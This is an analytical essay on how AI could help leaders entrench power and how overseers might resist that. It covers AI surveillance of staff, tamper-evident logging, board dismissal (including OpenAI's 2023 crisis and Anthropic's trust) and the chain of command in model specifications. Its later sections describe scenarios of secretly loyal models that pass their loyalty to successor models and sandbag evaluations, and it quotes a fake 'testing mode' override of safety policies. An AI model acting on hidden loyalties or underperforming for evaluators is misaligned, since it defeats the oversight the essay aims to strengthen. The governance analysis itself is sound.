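The study covers systems with enough public documentation and examines features that enable abuse, leaving those that prevent it to later research. It therefore can't show how often safeguards work. One safeguard did work in Amsterdam, which abandoned a welfare-fraud system after audits found bias.

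None of these studies measured whether officers, officials or employees became less able to resist a leader. The direct evidence on insiders is mainly historical cases and formal models, so any claim about AI and insiders is partly inference.

### How cheap it could be to watch insiders

Insiders are easier to monitor than citizens in one respect, because their employer already owns the devices, accounts and buildings they use. If the 5,000 staff of a ministry or company each send 40 messages a day, they send 200,000 in total. Someone who spends 30 seconds on each message can read 960 in eight hours, so reading them all would take about 208 people, or one for every 24 staff. Even North Korea has only one security agent or informant for every 40 people, by Greitens's estimate.

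A language model could read the same messages for $80 a day, assuming 400 tokens per message and a price of $1 per million tokens. Tokens are the small pieces of text that models process, and the daily total would be 80 million. The model could also read login histories, lists of opened files and door-badge records. Together, these might show that an auditor had opened an unusual payment file and then visited a lawyer, even if neither had written about it.

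Such monitoring would most harm people deciding whether to refuse an unlawful order. Singh's work on coups suggests that they need to know what others will do. Asking around is dangerous if the leader's office can see who is talking to whom, and staff who merely think that someone reads their messages may stop asking, even if the leader never finds a plot.

Xu's reasoning may apply to organizations too. A chief executive who can't identify the likely objectors has to keep the whole staff reasonably content, for example by explaining controversial decisions or dropping unpopular ones. If monitoring identified the 20 people most likely to organize resistance, the executive could move them elsewhere and concede nothing to the others. No study has tested this in a workplace.

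Insiders also have defences that citizens lack. They know how the organization's systems work, some of them run those systems, and they can meet in person or use their own phones. Monitoring can have legitimate purposes, such as tracing leaks, so an assessor should not treat all of it as a sign of entrenchment. It is a stronger sign if the monitoring covers lawyers, auditors and board members, or if the leader's office can read the results without anyone else knowing.

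### Whether monitoring misleads the leader

*Spirals of Delusion*, a 2022 Foreign Affairs essay by Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace, argues that AI may leave autocrats worse informed. Democratic leaders learn about their mistakes from elections, journalists and open criticism. Autocrats suppress these sources, so their AI systems learn from data distorted by fear and censorship. For example, if police search one group more often, they record more offences there, and a system trained on those records will direct them to search that group again. The ruler sees the system's output as independent confirmation of what he already believed.

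The essay appeared before general-purpose language models came into wide use, and these models weaken part of its argument. A model trained on a wide range of text doesn't need a ministry's past verdicts to understand a message. It can also examine what insiders do, and the argument is weaker there than it is for what they think. An official can fake enthusiasm in an email, but it is harder to fake a record of which files she opened, unless she can alter the records.

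Even with a better model, a leader who dismisses everyone the monitor flags will never learn how many would have stayed loyal. A monitor that checks 10,000 people each week and wrongly flags one in 1,000 will also produce 10 false alarms a week, or 520 a year, even if nobody is plotting anything. A suspicious leader may take these alarms as evidence of widespread disloyalty and demand a more sensitive monitor.

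A model may also give leaders the answers they want to hear. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* recommends testing government systems for honesty, resistance to manipulation and a tendency to flatter users, and says current ways of measuring these qualities are insufficient. Subordinates can also use AI to mislead the leader. An official with a model as compliant as those in Köbis and colleagues' experiments could produce hundreds of plausible false reports.

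Damaging information about staff can also keep honest people quiet. Hubert and Little model a leader who holds compromising files, or kompromat, on subordinates. The threat of exposure can make some subordinates report more truthfully. But the files may leak by accident, and people may suffer because others know the organization keeps such files. A subordinate who would otherwise have told the truth may then say nothing.

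Farrell, Newman and Wallace's argument still holds for attitudes and for judgments the leader never tests. But that offers insiders little protection, because staff may obey out of fear whether or not the monitor is accurate.

### Records that outside overseers can read

The same technology can make a leader easier to watch. A minister can give an aide an unlawful order in private without leaving a record, but an AI agent needs its instructions in a form that software can store. Forethought argues that AI systems are in principle much easier to audit than people, because they reason in writing and create records that other AI systems can check. The written reasoning can be incomplete or misleading, so overseers should give more weight to records from separate software, such as who gave the instruction, which files the agent opened and which commands it ran.

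Records help only if someone other than the leader has them. Forethought notes that government contracts often require AI companies to keep no data, so the only copy may belong to the agency whose conduct is in question. Forethought proposes that the United States require full logging of government AI use and treat the logs as federal records. Software would alert a court or congressional committee to suspicious activity.

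*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) recommends that AI companies set up a team and an oversight board to supervise internal use of their most advanced systems. Companies would also limit access according to need, combine technical monitoring with human review, and share key information with government agencies. But if the chief executive appoints the team and the board, they will restrain the staff more than they restrain the chief executive.

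At least one complete copy of the logs should therefore go to a body whose members, budget and premises the leader does not control. A ministry could send it to a court or the legislature's audit office, and a company could send it to a regulator or to an outside auditor that the chief executive can neither choose nor dismiss. The organization should send the copy as the work happens, because a leader who has a day to edit the records can remove the entries that matter.

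A simple technique makes later edits visible. Each new entry includes a short code that software calculates from the entry before it. If someone changes an old entry, the codes after it no longer match. An outside body that stores the latest code every hour can detect the change, even if it has never read the entries.

The codes can't reveal work that nobody logged. The organization's computers should therefore run powerful models only through software that records their use, and inspectors should compare the logs with the amount of computing the organization used. If the logs account for 800 of the 1,000 hours that a group of chips was running, someone has to explain the other 200.

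Complete logs also contain the questions and drafts of ordinary staff, so a leader who could search them freely could easily find critics. The table shows one way to divide access to the logs.

| Reader | May read | May not read |
|---|---|---|
| Leader's office | Its own requests, and general reports on cost and faults | Other people's requests, or any search by overseers |
| Internal security staff | Entries about a specific incident, with outside approval | Contacts between staff and overseers |
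| Outside reviewers | Who instructed which system and when, plus the full text of flagged and randomly chosen entries | Other full text, unless a second body approves |
| Separate auditor | Every search that anyone makes of the logs | Full text that has no bearing on a suspicious search |

Reviewers can't read everything, so they need both automatic alerts and random samples. If a leader's office makes 50 improper requests and reviewers read a random 2 percent of all entries, the chance that they read at least one of the 50 is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. If they recognize only one in five of the improper requests they read, the chance of finding any falls to about 18 percent. Vague entries make improper requests harder to recognize. American police must enter a reason when they search the licence-plate database of the company Flock Safety, but Sania and colleagues report that the reasons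 are often so vague that audits are ineffective. The software should therefore require a case number or a named legal basis that reviewers can verify, instead of accepting a word such as "investigation".

Staff can report things that logs don't record, such as why a request was unusual or what someone said before making it. They need a way to report that avoids every system the leader can read, because just opening the reporting site on an office laptop may identify a worker. The outside body should run the channel, accept anonymous reports, and have reviewers with security clearance for secret work. Forethought also wants national security staff to be able to take concerns to Congress.

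Overseers can accidentally expose a source when they follow up on a complaint. If they ask for one file the day after, the leader may guess who complained, so they should routinely collect large batches of records from whole departments. The organization should also send them a list of every dismissal, transfer and loss of system access. They can then check it for retaliation against people who reported, without revealing those people's names to the employer. Sources still need legal protection because secrecy may fail.

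An assessor can test the arrangement with a drill. With the overseers' permission, someone places a harmless imitation of a forbidden request in the logs and sends a matching report through the staff channel. The assessor then measures how long the log entry and the report each take to reach someone with the authority to stop the act. If they take three weeks and retraining a model takes two days, a court may be able to use the logs to punish the leader, but nobody will see them in time to prevent the retraining.

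## Check who can appoint and remove the leader

Overseers who learn of an unlawful act in time still need power over the person responsible, and the strongest is the power to dismiss. Nearly every organization formally gives someone the power to dismiss its leader. Leaders often keep their positions anyway, because the people who could dismiss them owe them their seats or can't agree on when to do it. An assessor should find out whether a dismissal would last if the leader resisted it.

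### Why allies tolerate small gains

A dictator's allies can't go to court when he breaks a promise to share power. Svolik, who counted how often insiders overthrow dictators, argues that the allies' only real way to enforce the promise is to threaten to overthrow him. But joining a rebellion is dangerous, so the threat deters large betrayals better than small ones.

In an invented example, an ally loses 2 units each time a leader takes a little more power, and 50 if he joins a rebellion that fails. At first, a rebellion has only a 10 percent chance of failing. The ally's expected gain from rebelling is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and his expected loss is 0.1 × 50 = 5, so he doesn't rebel. After the leader has taken more power five times, the ally has lost 10 units in total, but the leader is stronger and a rebellion now has a 40 percent chance of failing. The expected gain is 0.6 × 10 = 6 and the expected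 loss is 0.4 × 50 = 20, so he still doesn't rebel.

If the ally had known that four more gains would follow, he should have rebelled at the start, because 0.9 × 10 = 9, which is more than 5. He usually can't know this. A leader who replaces one minister or skips one meeting may have a good reason, and allies who rebelled every time would destroy their own government.

Svolik calls a ruler whose allies can still threaten him a contested autocrat, and one who has escaped their control an established autocrat. He expects few leaders to become established, because each step toward it carries some risk of a rebellion. If those who succeed ever lose power, it is likely to be for reasons unrelated to their inner circle. Stalin died of a stroke, a popular uprising brought down Muammar Qaddafi, and a foreign army removed Saddam Hussein.

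Regular meetings can help allies notice what a leader is doing. *The Foundations of Limited Authoritarian Government* (Boix and Svolik, 2009) presents a formal model in which allies without such meetings can't tell whether a ruler is lying when he says there is no money to share. They have to threaten rebellion every time he says it. If bad years come two years in five and a rebellion succeeds half the time, even an honest ruler has a 20 percent chance of losing power each year. A council that reviews the accounts removes this danger for both sides.

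The model also explains why a council stops working when the leader becomes too strong. Suppose governing a country takes 60 percent of the power in it. A leader who holds 10 percent needs allies who hold another 50. His opponents hold the remaining 40, so to replace him they need allies with 20 percent to change sides, which is two fifths of the allies' power. If the leader's share grows to 30 percent, he needs allies with only 30, and his opponents would have to win over two thirds of that power, or all of it if his share reaches 40 percent and his allies hold only 20.

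The Soviet Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, changed in this way while its written rules stayed essentially the same. Until the purges of 1936–38, its members generally followed rules about membership, agendas and decisions. Afterwards, Stalin made decisions with four to eight people he chose, often late at night and without records. When illness and absences from Moscow weakened his hold between 1950 and 1952, the other members began to meet formally again, about 40 times a year. An assessor should therefore check whether a board's members make decisions where its rules say they do.

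### How to recognize personal rule

Political scientists call a leader's control over the bodies meant to constrain him "personalism." The most widely used measure comes from Barbara Geddes, Joseph Wright and Erica Frantz, who studied 280 autocratic regimes that took power between 1945 and 2010. According to *Paths to Power*, Al Majalla's review of their book *How Dictatorships Work*, they found that rulers who control the security forces or build a ruling party tend to stay in power.

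Researchers look for eight signs of personal rule, which *Personalism in Dictatorships*, by Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, divides into four military and four civilian signs. The military signs are that the leader personally controls the security services, creates armed units loyal to himself, promotes loyal officers or retires others, and imprisons or kills officers without a fair trial. The civilian signs are that he makes office depend on loyalty to him, founds a new party after taking power, controls appointments to the party's executive committee, and either has no such committee or has one that simply approves his decisions.

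The last two signs apply almost unchanged to a company, with the board in place of the committee. They can also appear early. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda find that personal control rises fastest in a leader's first years and slows after about twenty years. Control of the armed forces is usually ahead of control of the party. The average leader in their data lasts 8.81 years, so the later figures describe only leaders who stayed in power unusually long.

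Geddes and her co-authors also argue that a divided leadership is easy to dominate, because the dictator can bargain with each member separately and win their support by giving less in return. A chief executive who settles matters with directors one at a time has the same advantage. Directors can reduce that advantage by meeting regularly without the executive and comparing what each has heard.

### Whether a named successor restrains a leader

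We can learn little about how constrained a dictator is from whether the regime has a party or a parliament, because most do. Meng reports in *Constraining Dictatorship* that between 1946 and 2008, autocratic leaders had a ruling party 87 percent of the time and a legislature 85 percent of the time. Yet 44 percent of leadership changes in autocracies were not peaceful.

Meng compares Tanzania and Guinea, which both had a single ruling party, a working legislature and regular elections after independence. Tanzania's constitution eventually limited presidents' terms and named the vice president as successor, and presidents rarely replaced their vice presidents. Julius Nyerere retired in 1985, and the same party still governed after four peaceful changes of leader. Guinea's constitution had no clear succession procedure, which helped Ahmed Sékou Touré appear irreplaceable. He left the posts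 of prime minister and defence minister empty for more than half his time in office, and his defence ministers lasted less than three years on average. When he died in 1984, soldiers seized power, disbanded the party and dissolved the legislature.

Meng concludes that an institution restrains a leader only if it gives power to someone else. A vice president or defence minister who stays in office can build a following and becomes the obvious person to support if the leader breaks his promises. Dissatisfied insiders can then agree more easily on a replacement, which is part of the coordination problem that Singh found in Ghana's coups. *Winning the Game of Thrones* (Meng 2021), a separate study of African autocracies, found that peaceful transitions were more likely where the constitution named the vice president as successor. Meng argues that naming a successor with no power base is ineffective.

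A powerful successor may also be tempted to take over early. Political scientists call this the crown-prince problem, and the longest record of it comes from European monarchies. *Delivering Stability* (Kokkonen and Sundell, 2014) covers 961 monarchs in 42 states between 1000 and 1800. It compares primogeniture, in which the eldest son inherits, with election by the elite and with seniority, in which the ruler's eldest brother comes next. The last column of the table divides the share of monarchs deposed by the average length of reign.

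| Succession rule | Monarchs | Deposed by domestic rivals | Average reign, years | Average age gap to successor, years | Depositions per 100 years of rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Primogeniture | 451 | 16% | 21.6 | 22.3 | 0.7 |
| Election | 386 | 49% | 12.4 | 15.3 | 4.0 |
| Seniority | 124 | 57% | 9.1 | 9.6 | 6.3 |

Kokkonen and Sundell explain the pattern by the heir's age. A son can wait for the throne, while a brother only slightly younger than the king may die before him. An elected monarchy has no crown prince to threaten the king, but its nobles don't know who will rule next, so they have less reason to stay loyal as he ages. Primogeniture also spread as European states were becoming more stable, so part of the raw difference in risk may have other causes. The risk under primogeniture was still lower when Kokkonen and Sundell allowed for trends over time and compared monarchs within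 the same state.

### What succession rules do to the risk of a coup

Modern dictators also seem to face fewer coup attempts when they have succession rules. Frantz and Stein (2017) argue in *Countering Coups* that ambitious insiders who expect a turn in power would rather wait than plot, so would-be plotters have fewer partners. The study uses a statistical method meant to separate the effect of the rules from the reasons rulers adopt them.

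Sharman (2023), in *Coup Risk and Designated Successors in Autocracies*, doubts that the rules themselves reduce coups. He estimated coup risk in 103 countries from 2,400 yearly observations and found that autocracies at higher risk were less likely to have a vice president. If only secure rulers dare to name a successor, those rulers would face fewer coups with or without one. Sharman also points out that naming one person disappoints everyone else. In Zimbabwe, Robert Mugabe's decision to favour his wife as successor triggered his downfall in 2017. Mexico's ruling party avoided this problem between 1934 and 2000 by having each president keep several ministers in contention until late in his term, and had eleven peaceful transitions.

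Parties and legislatures also have a limited effect. Kim and Sudduth's *Political institutions and coups in dictatorships* divides 310 coup attempts between 1946 and 2010 by what the plotters wanted. In 117 of them, members of the ruling group tried to replace the leader and keep the regime. Parties and legislatures made these attempts less likely, probably because insiders had a safer way to restrain the leader. They made no clear difference to the other 193 attempts, in which the plotters wanted to replace the whole ruling group.

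The number of coups avoided is only indirect evidence of whether anyone could lawfully remove a leader. Meng's reasoning about credible replacements is more useful here. A board can lawfully dismiss a chief executive at any time, but may not dare to if nobody else could run the company.

### How chief executives entrench themselves

Unlike Stalin's colleagues, a company's directors can rely on courts to enforce their vote to dismiss a chief executive. One who wants to become hard to remove therefore has to influence who votes or make dismissal too costly.

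Unequal voting shares can give a founder almost complete control over who can dismiss him. If his shares carry ten votes each and everyone else's carry one, a founder with 10 percent of the shares has 100 votes for every 90 held by others, or about 53 percent of the total. Anything above one eleventh of the shares gives him a majority. Since shareholders normally elect the directors, he then chooses the people who would have to dismiss him.

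Even without special shares, an executive who stays long enough will see most of the board change. In *Co-opted Boards*, Coles, Daniel and Naveen (2014) measured the share of directors who joined after the chief executive took office. As this share rose, the executive became less likely to lose the job for poor performance, and the executive's pay went up without becoming more closely tied to results. Counting formally independent directors can therefore mislead. If eight of a board's ten directors have no business or family ties to the chief executive, but five of those eight joined after the executive took office, only three are both formally independent and there from before the executive's tenure. Coles and colleagues found that this narrower count was a better predictor of how well a board monitors than the usual count.

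Senior managers can also restrain a chief executive. In *Bottom-Up Corporate Governance* (2013), Landier, Sauvagnat and colleagues counted top executives who had joined the company before its current chief executive took over. Companies with fewer of them were less profitable and earned worse returns for shareholders after large acquisitions, even after accounting for board independence. This may be because such managers are more willing to object to a bad plan, and a chief executive who needs their cooperation has to listen.

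Both studies report correlations, which may have other explanations. A successful executive stays longer and so appoints more directors and managers, while a new one may replace the old team because the company is already in trouble. The studies also measure pay, profit and dismissals, not whether people obey unlawful orders. They are still a good reason to record when each director and senior manager joined, since those dates are easy to check and hard to disguise.

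Chief executives can also make themselves hard to replace. Shleifer and Vishny (1989), in *Management Entrenchment*, argued that managers favour investments that are worth more under their own leadership than under anyone else's. In an AI company, these might include personal relationships with investors, chip suppliers and heads of government. Like Guinea's missing succession rule, such relationships make the leader appear irreplaceable and, to some extent, become so.

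### The removal and return of OpenAI's chief executive

In November 2023, the board of OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had unusually strong formal powers. It governed a non-profit that controlled the business, and its duty was to the non-profit's mission of benefiting humanity rather than to investors. Its six members were chief executive Sam Altman, president and board chair Greg Brockman, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Adam D'Angelo, Tasha McCauley and Helen Toner.

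On Friday 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders dismissed Altman and removed Brockman from the board. They said that Altman had not been consistently candid with them but gave no examples. Brockman resigned from the company that day. Microsoft, which had committed about $13 billion to OpenAI, heard the news only shortly before the public did.

The directors appointed Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive, but she soon joined the effort to bring Altman back. On Sunday they replaced her with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the video site Twitch. Within hours Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman and Brockman to lead a new research group.

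By the end of Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow them unless the board reinstated Altman and resigned. The letter said Microsoft had assured the signers of jobs. Murati and Sutskever both signed, and Sutskever said publicly that he regretted his part in the dismissal. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Sutskever, McCauley and Toner left the board, and D'Angelo stayed on with two new members, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers.

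The law firm WilmerHale later reviewed the events for the new board. In March 2024, OpenAI reported that the firm had found that the old directors acted within their discretion, but that Altman's conduct had not required them to remove him. He rejoined the board the same month. In May, Toner said Altman had repeatedly withheld information from the directors and had given them inaccurate accounts of the company's safety processes. Taylor replied that concerns about product safety had not caused the dismissal.

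The directors removed Altman lawfully, but his removal lasted only five days. They had no successor the staff would follow, and they would not explain their decision, so employees had little reason to trust them over Altman. Microsoft made the employees' threat to leave believable by offering to hire them, and it had the money and computers to continue the work. Many employees also had a financial reason to sign the letter making that threat, since they were about to sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. The letter doesn't show whether they signed out of loyalty to Altman, self-interest or honest disagreement with the board.

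OpenAI proposed in December 2024 to end the non-profit's control of the business, but dropped the plan in May 2025 after discussions with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. In October 2025, OpenAI reorganized the business as a public benefit corporation, a company that must consider its stated mission as well as profit. The non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the rest. The foundation kept the right to appoint and remove the company's directors, and its safety committee kept the power to halt a release.

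Altman could still formally be removed. But the foundation and the company had nearly the same directors at first, so those directors were largely overseeing themselves. D'Angelo was the only outside director left from the board that had dismissed Altman. By Coles and colleagues' reasoning, directors who owe their seats to the settlement that restored a chief executive would need particularly strong evidence before trying to remove him.

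### Anthropic's trust and its founders' share

Anthropic's founders, who had left OpenAI, divided control differently. The company's filing to go public, on 26 October 2026, gives public shareholders almost no say, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure* (2026). The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority of the board, and its trustees may not directly hold shares in Anthropic. On almost everything else, a single share carries 50.1 percent of the vote. The seven co-founders hold that share through their own company, and lose its votes once fewer than three of them have remained there for 90 days.

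A board normally appoints and dismisses the chief executive, so directors elected by the trust could remove a founder from that job even if every founder objected. The founders could still decide most shareholder votes. If their holding company acts by simple majority, four founders could control its deciding vote while all seven remain, and two could do so if only three remain.

The trust's powers have no end date but can be amended, so it matters a great deal who can change them. Anthropic is incorporated in Delaware, where changing a company's charter usually requires approval from both the board and the shareholders. An assessor should check whether the founders' shares count in such a vote, whether the trustees can block it, and who chooses the trustees. When Anthropic described the trust in 2023, trustees served one-year terms and elected their own successors, which protects them from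 the founders but also from everyone else.

There is a serious case for founder control at an AI company. Founders with a voting majority can delay a profitable model that seems dangerous, even if other shareholders object. They can also refuse to sell the company to a less careful buyer. At OpenAI, a board devoted to the mission gave way when investors and employees with valuable shares opposed it. Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80 percent of their equity, and the special share lets them do so without losing control. They would then gain less personally from a reckless release.

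Research on ordinary companies gives reasons for doubt. *Extreme Governance* (Gompers, Ishii and Metrick, 2010) found that American companies with unequal voting shares were worth more when insiders were entitled to more of the profits and less when insiders had more of the votes, although the result was less certain in stricter tests. The usual explanation is that people who control a company without owning much of it bear little of the loss from their mistakes. By that reasoning, giving away equity while keeping the votes makes founders less careful with other people's money, though it also makes them less greedy. *The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation* (Cremers, Lauterbach and Pajuste) found that investors at first valued companies with unequal votes more highly than similar ones with equal votes, but that the premium faded within about six to nine years.

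Share prices don't show whether founders would use a powerful AI system lawfully. The stronger objection is that founder control protects founders whether their judgment is good or bad. Shareholders who trust the founders today couldn't vote them out if the founders changed their minds, fell out or broke the law. A trust that can replace the board in practice partly answers this objection, so its independence matters more at Anthropic than an ordinary shareholder's vote would.

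### What happens to staff leverage when AI does the work

OpenAI's employees could reverse the board's decision because the company was worth little without them. Rose Hadshar of Forethought argued in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organization, that AI could remove this kind of leverage. Workers have always been able to withhold their labor because nobody can confiscate their ability to work, but doing so achieves little if AI can do the same work. She was describing future systems and said she would expect only moderate concentration of power if AI stopped improving.

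AI companies also have commercial reasons to automate the work of the people with the most leverage. Stix and colleagues note that AI researchers are these companies' scarcest and most valuable labour, and that the first company to automate their work may be able to extend its lead.

The numbers from 2023 give a rough idea of how much automation a company would need to withstand a mass resignation. If 700 of 770 employees had left, each of the remaining 70 would have had to do 11 people's work. The 45-fold rise in code per engineer at Anthropic well exceeds that, but the company's overall progress has sped up far less, so a mass resignation there would probably still do great damage. Those who left could also take their knowledge to competitors.

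In 2023 the staff used their leverage to restore a leader whom the board had lawfully removed. Automation could make some dismissals easier by reducing that leverage. A board that controlled the models and computers could keep the company running after a walkout while a new chief executive rebuilt the staff. If the old chief executive controlled them instead, neither a board vote nor a walkout might be enough to remove the leader. Before relying on a power of dismissal, an assessor should find out who can cancel the leader's access to the systems, and whether that person would do so within minutes of the board's order.

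### Whether dissenters should leave

In an October 2026 essay, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading AI companies. The economist Albert Hirschman described the choice these staff face in his book *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). Members of a failing organization can leave or try to change it from within, and the pressure to improve may weaken if its strongest critics leave.

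When careful employees leave, a company loses their skills and the reassurance they gave customers, regulators and colleagues. Leaving can also free them to speak. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticize it, even though he expected to lose his shares. His departure changed the company's policy by exposing agreements that outsiders didn't know about. After the news site Vox reported on them, OpenAI said it would not enforce them and released most former employees from them.

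Resignations can also remove people whom a leader would otherwise have to screen out. In the earlier screening example, a leader who picked 20 of 10,000 employees at random had a 12 percent chance of avoiding all 1,000 who would refuse an unlawful order. If 500 of the refusers resign in protest, 500 remain among 9,500 employees, and the chance rises to 34 percent. Because the leader has dismissed nobody, overseers have no purge to notice.

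Automation strengthens both the case for leaving and the case for staying. People whose work AI will soon take over have more bargaining power now than they will next year, which is a reason to use it. But as staff numbers fall, each person who can still see what the systems are doing becomes more valuable as a witness. An engineer who mainly makes models more capable therefore has a stronger reason to leave than a security administrator who could block an unlawful retraining, or an auditor who would be the first to know of it.

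Bengio's advice is most persuasive if many people leave together and state what would bring them back. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees made the same demand, and it was met in five days without their having to resign. When people resign a few at a time, the company has time to hire replacements or, increasingly, to automate their jobs. Staff who want to restrain a leader could agree in advance which acts would make them stop work together, such as retraining a model to serve one person, and tell the board what they had agreed. Directors considering a dismissal would then know whether the staff were likely to support them, which OpenAI's directors learned only after they had voted.

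## Check whose orders the AI systems follow

After a board dismisses its chief executive, the company's AI systems may still follow his instructions. Whoever configured those systems decided whose orders they would accept, and in a crisis that decision could matter more than the board's vote. An assessor should find out who made that decision, who can change it, and whether anyone could tell if the systems were secretly following someone else's orders.

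### How the three risk factors work

An AI system has a singular loyalty if its designers openly make it obey one person or small group above the law and the institution. This could happen without a plot. Forethought imagines an AI company that replaces its senior engineers with a system that follows any legal instruction. Some engineers ask for ethical limits, but managers reject the limits because they would slow the work. The system will carry out harmful instructions that no law forbids. In another scenario, an army under pressure from a rival power hurries to buy robots that obey both the law and the head of state, without settling which takes priority.

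Both scenarios assume that AI can do the work of engineers or soldiers and that institutions have deployed it widely. A leader in that position would have little need for Quinlivan's community of trust or for subsidies to keep people loyal.

A secret loyalty in an AI system would give someone influence inside an institution that somebody else commands. Iraq's Military Security Service gained this kind of influence by placing agents at every level of the armed forces. A secretly loyal model could give it to an executive at the company that built the model, while appearing to serve the ministry or army that bought it. At present, many employees would have a chance to notice the loyalty, but far fewer would if AI did most of the development. Forethought also warns that a compromised model could pass its loyalty on to the models it helps to build, long before any army considers buying one. The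 argument assumes either that hiding a loyalty is easier than finding one, or that auditors have weaker AI or less access than the company they are auditing. Forethought acknowledges that detection may improve too.

Exclusive access means that a few people can use far stronger AI than anyone else, for example to design weapons, plan political strategy or break into computer systems. This could be dangerous even if the army had adopted no AI, because the group could use its lead to build its own weapons. Exclusive access serves the same purpose as a better-armed parallel force, such as the Republican Guards who received Syria's new tanks before the 1973 war. This assumes that the lead is too large for others to respond in time.

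Each of these three makes the others more dangerous. A chief executive whose AI workforce obeys him openly could order it to plant secret loyalties without any human witness. A secretly loyal model could also deliberately perform badly when outsiders evaluate it, so that they underestimate what its owner can do. An assessor who finds one of the three should look harder for the other two. This reasoning rests on scenarios, which the historical parallels make easier to follow but not more likely.

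### What OpenAI and Anthropic tell their models to obey

AI developers publish model specifications, which describe how their models should behave and whose instructions they should follow. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every instruction one of five levels of authority. Root rules rank highest, followed by OpenAI's system-level instructions, then instructions from developers who build products on the model, then those from users. Guidelines rank lowest and are defaults that even a hint from the user can override.

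Until September 2025, the top rules had the same authority as OpenAI's own system messages. OpenAI then ranked the rules above the messages, according to its *Model Release Notes* (2026). In one example in the Spec, a system message announces a special testing mode and tells the model to ignore all safety policies. The model should still refuse a request that breaks one of the top rules. An OpenAI executive who tried to unlock a public model this way should get the same refusal.

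But root rules come only from the Spec and its detailed policies, and OpenAI writes the Spec, as Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) reports. An executive who can't override a rule with a message could try to have staff rewrite the rule and retrain the model. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz saw this problem in the February 2025 version, observing in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that whoever controls the top-level rules could point the system at any goal.

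OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values on 29 October 2026, in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*: faithfulness to human intent, minimizing harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found the chain of command and the "red lines" essentially unchanged. In the red lines, OpenAI promises to keep its models out of persecution and mass surveillance and not to let anyone use them to erode participation in civic processes.

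Some of the smaller changes are relevant to a leader's power. Models should now actively support oversight, correction and shutdown, and should flag signs that someone has compromised oversight. They should not get around a prohibition by delegating the forbidden task. However, OpenAI moved the rule on controlling side effects from the root level to the user level, so users can explicitly override it. Mowshowitz regrets this, although it may make little practical difference because users could already authorize most side effects.

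Anthropic relies less on ranked instructions and more on the model's judgment. It uses *Claude's Constitution* (2026) in training and treats it as the final authority on how it wants Claude to behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an essay in the *California Law Review*, singles out the passage on illegitimate power as the most striking. In that passage, Anthropic compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters, and wants it to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself."

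The reasoning behind the passage is close to Forethought's. Power grabs have needed the help of many people, who could prevent them by refusing, and Anthropic wants Claude to help prevent them in the same way. To judge whether a use of power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether the people using it gained it by a fair process, whether they are acting openly, and whether courts, elections or a free press can still check that power.

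Anthropic also limits what Claude may do after refusing. Claude may object and withhold its help, but it should not lie, sabotage the work, or resist retraining or shutdown. If someone at Anthropic tries to train it without authority, or the company itself commits extreme misconduct, Claude should stop helping and become passive. A usurper inside the company would then lose Claude's help, but Claude would not work against them.

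| Question | OpenAI's Model Spec | Claude's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Can the developer order a forbidden act? | Not by a message, because root rules rank higher | No, if the act would help concentrate power illegitimately |
| How does the model decide? | Mainly by ranked instructions and rules | Mainly by judgment, with a few absolute limits |
| May the model report misconduct on its own initiative? | No | In practice no, for now |
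| Which models may fall outside the document? | Unrestricted versions for safety testing | Some specialized models |
| Who can change the document? | OpenAI | Anthropic, with no approver named |

The fourth row shows where these documents are weakest. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that models without the usual restrictions can be very useful for safety testing, and that the models it deploys publicly should comply with the Spec. This makes sense for testing, but a chief executive would be well placed to obtain the unrestricted version. According to *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, Anthropic's document does not govern the military version of Claude, so limits on that version depend more on contract terms. Anthropic and the US Defense Department fell out over those terms in February 2026. A published specification can thus be a poor guide to what a general or an executive can order, even when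 it accurately describes what the public will experience.

A company can also change its AI's rules quickly. OpenAI revised its Spec at least five times between September 2025 and October 2026, often for ordinary reasons such as better guidance on teenage users. Mowshowitz points out in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* that Anthropic does not set out who must approve changes to its constitution, though he thinks it is too early to make the document hard to amend. He is probably right, since both companies are still learning how their rules work in practice. A company could keep amendments easy and still require a second body to approve any change to the few passages that limit its leaders.

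A broader objection, made in Lawfare, is that treating Claude as a good person hides the real power of the corporation that builds, configures and sells it. The objection is sound, but the documents are still useful. Because they are public, outsiders can compare versions line by line, as Mowshowitz did, and employees can point to the text if an executive asks them to train a model differently. Readers can't tell from the text whether the company trained the model on it, or whether the training worked. Both companies admit that their models don't always follow the documents.

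### When authorities disagree about what is legal

Requiring AI models to follow the law is one way to limit a leader's control without asking the models for moral judgments. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and three co-authors argue that AI agents in high-stakes settings such as government should be loyal to the people they work for only within the law. An agent would refuse an order that broke core parts of constitutional or criminal law, even if its user insisted. Older proposals required programmers to translate statutes into code, but O'Keefe and his co-authors think this is no longer necessary because language models can read and reason about laws as written. They would also place legal duties directly on the agents, which does not require giving the agents rights.

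Forethought recommends a similar rule but adds specific prohibitions, because some acts that could help a coup, such as planting a secret loyalty in a model, may not be illegal. A rule to follow the law may also fail if a leader changes the law first, or if a court sets aside a limit on the leader's power. Bolivia's constitutional court set aside such a limit for Evo Morales in 2017, and an AI system that followed the law would then have helped him as readily as his opponents.

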